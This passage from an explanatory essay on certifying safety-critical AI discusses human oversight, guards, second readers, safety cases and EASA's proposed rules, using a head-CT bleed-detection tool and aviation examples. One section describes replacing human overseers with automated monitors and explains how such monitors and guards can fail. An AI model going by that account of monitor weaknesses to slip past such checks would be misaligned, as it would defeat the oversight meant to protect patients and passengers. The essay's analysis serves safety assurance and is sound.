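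A provider that decides to exclude the old scanner after seeing the results needs a new test, because some group of scans will always have the worst results, even if only by chance. Staff must also be able to tell whether a case is excluded before they use the tool. They can do this for a scanner or an age group but not for faint bleeds, because nobody knows which patients have one until someone has read the scan.

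Giving the AI less authority keeps it in use but leaves the decision to a person. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The network comes from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer. Collins chose this function for a trial with the FAA because it only gives advice, which put it at the low-criticality level D. The company documented the network's operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could show compliance. The trial gave both sides experience with machine learning at little risk, but it does not show that the same evidence would be enough for a function whose failure could cause a crash.

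Giving the system less authority reduces the risk only if people check its suggestions, as with the aid that sequences arriving aircraft. EASA advises aviation authorities to ask whether people can realistically perform the role expected of them in abnormal operations as well as normal ones.

### Adding time or a second reviewer

More time helps an overseer who would catch the error, but too late. A factory can slow the robot arm, which reduces output. A hospital can have patients wait until a radiologist has finished a full reading, but waiting is also dangerous for a stroke patient who needs a drug to dissolve a clot.

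A second reviewer costs more than most remedies, and the benefit depends on how independent the review is. The 1,000 bleeds come from 20,000 scans, of which about 19,000 are reported as clear. Rereading those 19,000 at three minutes each takes 950 hours. If the second radiologist works independently and misses 20% of the remaining bleeds, the number missed overall falls from 19.5 to about four. With high dependence, the second radiologist misses 60%, and the number falls only to about 12. The hospital pays for 950 hours in both cases, so it should at least hide the first report from the second radiologist, which costs almost nothing.

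### When full verification makes qualification unnecessary

Aviation companies also use AI in work on the ground, such as design and maintenance. Before they rely on a software tool for this work, they may have to qualify it, which means showing that it is dependable enough for the task. In its 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA says a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output in safety-related work without such verification, the company should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

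The conditions are strict. Checking one output in ten is not full verification, and an engineer who reads the AI's answer before forming a view may not be independent. Even reviewing every output cannot reveal what the AI left out. Analysts could check every hazard scenario drafted by the language model and still overlook a hazard that is not among them. To verify that the list is complete, they would need their own way of finding hazards, and they might then have little use for the model.

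The exemption is therefore most useful where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, an AI might take hours to schedule maintenance for 200 aircraft, while a short conventional program can confirm in seconds that every inspection falls before its deadline. A similar approach may reach factories. The draft of ISO/IEC TS 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical systems.

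### Guards around the AI

A provider can also add a conventionally engineered component to stop the AI from causing harm. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call such components guards. The light curtain that stops the robot arm and the program that blocks landing gaps that are too small are both guards. A guard only has to keep the system within limits that engineers know to be safe, not find the best action. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, point out that engineers can protect a nuclear reactor using a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and flow, without monitoring the core in detail.

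Bloomfield and Rushby favour the "dependability" perspective, which requires a near-complete understanding of how critical components behave. They consider this infeasible for machine learning, so they conclude that the safety argument should depend on the guards and assume as little as possible about the AI. Under the rival "trustworthiness" perspective, developers try to assure the AI itself, as in EASA's learning assurance.

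The case for guards starts from the fact that testing alone cannot show that a system meets aviation's strictest targets. If all we know about a system is that it has run for *n* hours without failing, Bloomfield and Rushby put its chance of running another *n* hours without failure at about 50%.

Engineers of conventional systems need far less testing because they understand the design. If they are already 95% confident that it contains no dangerous faults, *n* hours without a failure make another 10*n* failure-free hours likely. They can use 10,000 hours of testing to support 100,000 hours of service in the first year, and then use that experience to support a larger fleet in the second. Developers of a neural network may not be able to do this, because they don't understand the network well enough to justify the initial 95% confidence.

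The main difficulty with guards is perception. A guard for a self-driving car has to locate the other vehicles, which usually takes machine learning. The head-CT tool is even harder to guard, since a program that could reliably detect when the tool had missed a bleed would itself be a better bleed detector. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the problem and regard the two perspectives as ends of a spectrum. They propose layers of protection, in which a guard that uses some AI has a simpler guard of its own, and so on down to a guard that uses no AI. They also suggest combining different kinds of AI, though two networks may well do poorly on the same images.

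Guards are the better choice when an ordinary sensor can measure the danger, such as a robot arm moving too close to a worker. When the danger is a wrong judgement, as in diagnosis, the provider has to assure the AI and the overseer as well as it can.

Under EASA's 2024 limits, adding a guard does not lower the level the AI must meet, so the manufacturer pays for the guard as well as for meeting that level. This is cautious, but it gives manufacturers less reason to build guards.

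A guard will also sometimes stop a system that was working correctly, and it brings hazards of its own, such as an arm that drops a casting when it halts suddenly. It protects people only if its limits are right, and even a perfectly built guard could have the wrong limits. Bloomfield and Rushby report that failures of modern aircraft have come from mistakes in the safety requirements, never from a failure to implement them. They cite the 737 MAX, whose designers did not deal with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

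### Replacing the overseer with a monitor

Some proposed systems would have no person watching them continuously. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of EASA's proposed Issue 03, describes two arrangements for Level 3. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" monitors the AI in place of a person. According to the post, EASA designed both to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act.

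Remote oversight has the same weakness as reading only the scans the head-CT tool has marked, because the person gets no alert when the system is confidently wrong. An assessor should count remote oversight as a safeguard only for failures that reliably trigger an alert and leave the person enough time to understand the situation.

An assessor can treat a delegated oversight system as a guard. Engineers can assure it by established methods if it is a conventional program that enforces known limits. If it uses AI to imitate a human observer, it needs as much evidence as the AI it monitors, plus evidence that the two do not fail together. It is also doubtful that this would legally count as human oversight, because Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system.

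Pilots' associations oppose the idea. ECA and IFALPA's *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025) says that AI must support pilots rather than replace them, and that humans must keep full control in all operations. The associations have an interest in protecting pilots' jobs, but an assessor still has to answer their point that human judgement is indispensable, because a monitor can respond only to situations that its designers foresaw or its training covered. The World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) makes the narrower demand that regulators define how much authority an air taxi's software has, as well as certifying that it works.

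None of this is settled. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had not yet responded to comments on its first proposed rules, which do not cover Level 3.

### Putting the argument in a safety case

Once a provider has chosen its remedies, it needs to show that together they make the system safe enough. It can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. The regulator sets the goals, and the company has to argue that it meets them. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and other British industries followed after accidents of their own.

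Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, adapt the method to AI. "BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case weighs safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects the technical claims to the social and ethical ones, and a grounded case builds on established safety practice. The argument has four parts:

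- The ethics argument covers trade-offs between safety and other principles, and whether the people affected can accept them.
- The system safety argument covers hazards and controls in the whole system, including human oversight.
- The argument for a purpose-specific model covers training data, test data and performance at the intended task.
- The argument for a general-purpose model covers the wider capabilities and risks of, for example, a large language model.

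The head-CT tool does only one job, so its safety case can leave out the last part. The top claim might be that radiologists using the tool on adults miss no more than 20 of 1,000 bleeds. A sketch of the supporting argument, with invented evidence, could look like this:

| Part | Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The tool misses no more than 5% of bleeds | A test on scans that several experts have read | Good for the scanners in the test |
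| System | Radiologists wrongly dismiss no more than 1% of correct marks | A trial with the hospital's own staff | Fair |
| System | **Radiologists overlook no more than 21% of the tool's misses** | 60 planted errors, of which they overlooked 12 | **Weakest claim: the true rate could be 30%** |
| System | Corrections reach the ward before patients go home | Three months of time records | Good by day, thin at night |
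| System | The hospital will notice if performance gets worse | Planted errors every month and a threshold for investigation | Untested |
| Ethics | No group of patients does worse with the tool than without it | Results by age and sex | Weak for small groups |

The claim about overlooked misses is the weakest because the top claim depends on it and the evidence leaves no margin. The radiologists also knew they were being tested, so they may do worse on an ordinary night. With high dependence, they would overlook about half of the tool's misses, and the total would rise to 36. By marking this claim as the weakest, the provider shows the assessor where to look first and which remedy would help most. A better model would help less because it would strengthen a claim that is already good.

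Habli and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases can turn into paperwork, a danger highlighted by a review of the loss of a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, in Afghanistan in 2006. They also report that critics see little robust evidence that safety cases work and say companies adopt them because the idea seems sensible. An assessor can reduce the risk of empty paperwork by asking someone outside the project to challenge the argument. In the head-CT case, that person might ask how many of the 60 planted errors were faint bleeds and how many the radiologists encountered at night.

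### Should benefits lower the level required?

Under traditional certification, regulators assess what happens when equipment fails but give no credit for the accidents it prevents. Equipment such as automatic stabilisation could prevent many helicopter accidents, but the cost of certification discouraged owners from installing it. In *Net Safety Benefit* (2021), a memorandum on small aircraft, EASA therefore offered to lower the development assurance level by one step, for example from B to C, if the equipment clearly made flying safer.

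The offer covers only single-engine aeroplanes and certain small helicopters. EASA decides each case through a board because it found such judgements "somewhat subjective". The severity class and the target probability stay the same, and EASA does not accept level D for catastrophic failures. The American standards body ASTM has a similar project, *New Practice for Establishing the Net Safety Benefit of Aircraft Systems*, to give the industry a common method for such comparisons.

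According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the proposed Issue 03 would extend the idea to AI. A board could again decide to lower the level by one, this time for an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or take the level below a set minimum.

Supporters can argue that delay also costs lives, since people die in accidents that a warning system would have prevented. Opponents can reply that an average gain may conceal a rare disaster. An invented example shows what the dispute depends on. Suppose that an AI warning system would save ten lives a year in a fleet of airliners. Development at the full level takes two years longer. At the lower level there is a 1% chance each year that a hidden fault causes a crash that kills 200 people, which is two expected deaths a year. For simplicity, the full level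 removes this risk. Over 20 years, the options compare as follows:

| Option | Lives saved by warnings | Expected deaths from the fault | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never install the system | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Install it now at the lower level | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| Wait two years for the full level | 180 | 0 | 180 |
| Install it now and upgrade to the full level after two years | 200 | 4 | 196 |

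The lower level looks much better than never installing the system, but it is worse than waiting for the full level, because the delay results in 20 deaths once while the extra risk continues every year. A permanent reduction is therefore easiest to justify where owners would otherwise never buy the equipment, which was EASA's argument for small aircraft. Where reaching the full level only takes longer, a temporary reduction makes more sense.

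If installing the system early were a mistake, experience would probably not reveal it. With a 1% chance of the crash each year, there is an 82% chance that 20 years pass without it, and the decision would then seem right. The 1% is also hard to verify, and a lower level omits the work that might have found the fault.

The proposed limits would exclude this example if the manufacturer recognised that the fault could be catastrophic. Boeing did not recognise this for MCAS, which it classified as "major". An assessor should therefore examine the severity class most closely when a provider asks for a reduction. EASA maintains that AI cannot lower safety expectations. A reduced level is formally consistent with this because the safety target stays the same, but it lowers confidence that the system meets the target.

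### When to refuse

Refusing a system is right when no affordable remedy brings the evidence up to the required level. A possible example from aviation is the plan to fly airliners with one pilot in the cockpit for part of the flight. EASA commissioned a study of the safety effects. The European Cockpit Association read the final report as a clear sign that the concept was not ready, in a statement reprinted in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. The association campaigns against the plan, so this is one party's reading. But the burden of proof was rightly on airlines to show that they can do without the second pilot, because that pilot is a safeguard they already have.

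Refusing the head-CT tool would be harder to defend. Without the tool, radiologists miss 50 of 1,000 bleeds. With it, they miss 24.5 even at the upper limit of the test, which falls short of the hospital's target but is much better than current practice. A second reader with high dependence would reduce the 24.5 to about 15. The assessor could therefore accept the tool for adults for one year, provided that a second radiologist rereads every scan reported as clear and the hospital plants errors each month to check both readers. If the first readers miss far fewer than 21% of the tool's errors, the hospital can apply to drop the second reading and save the 950 hours. If it cannot staff the second reading at night, the approval should cover only the day shift.
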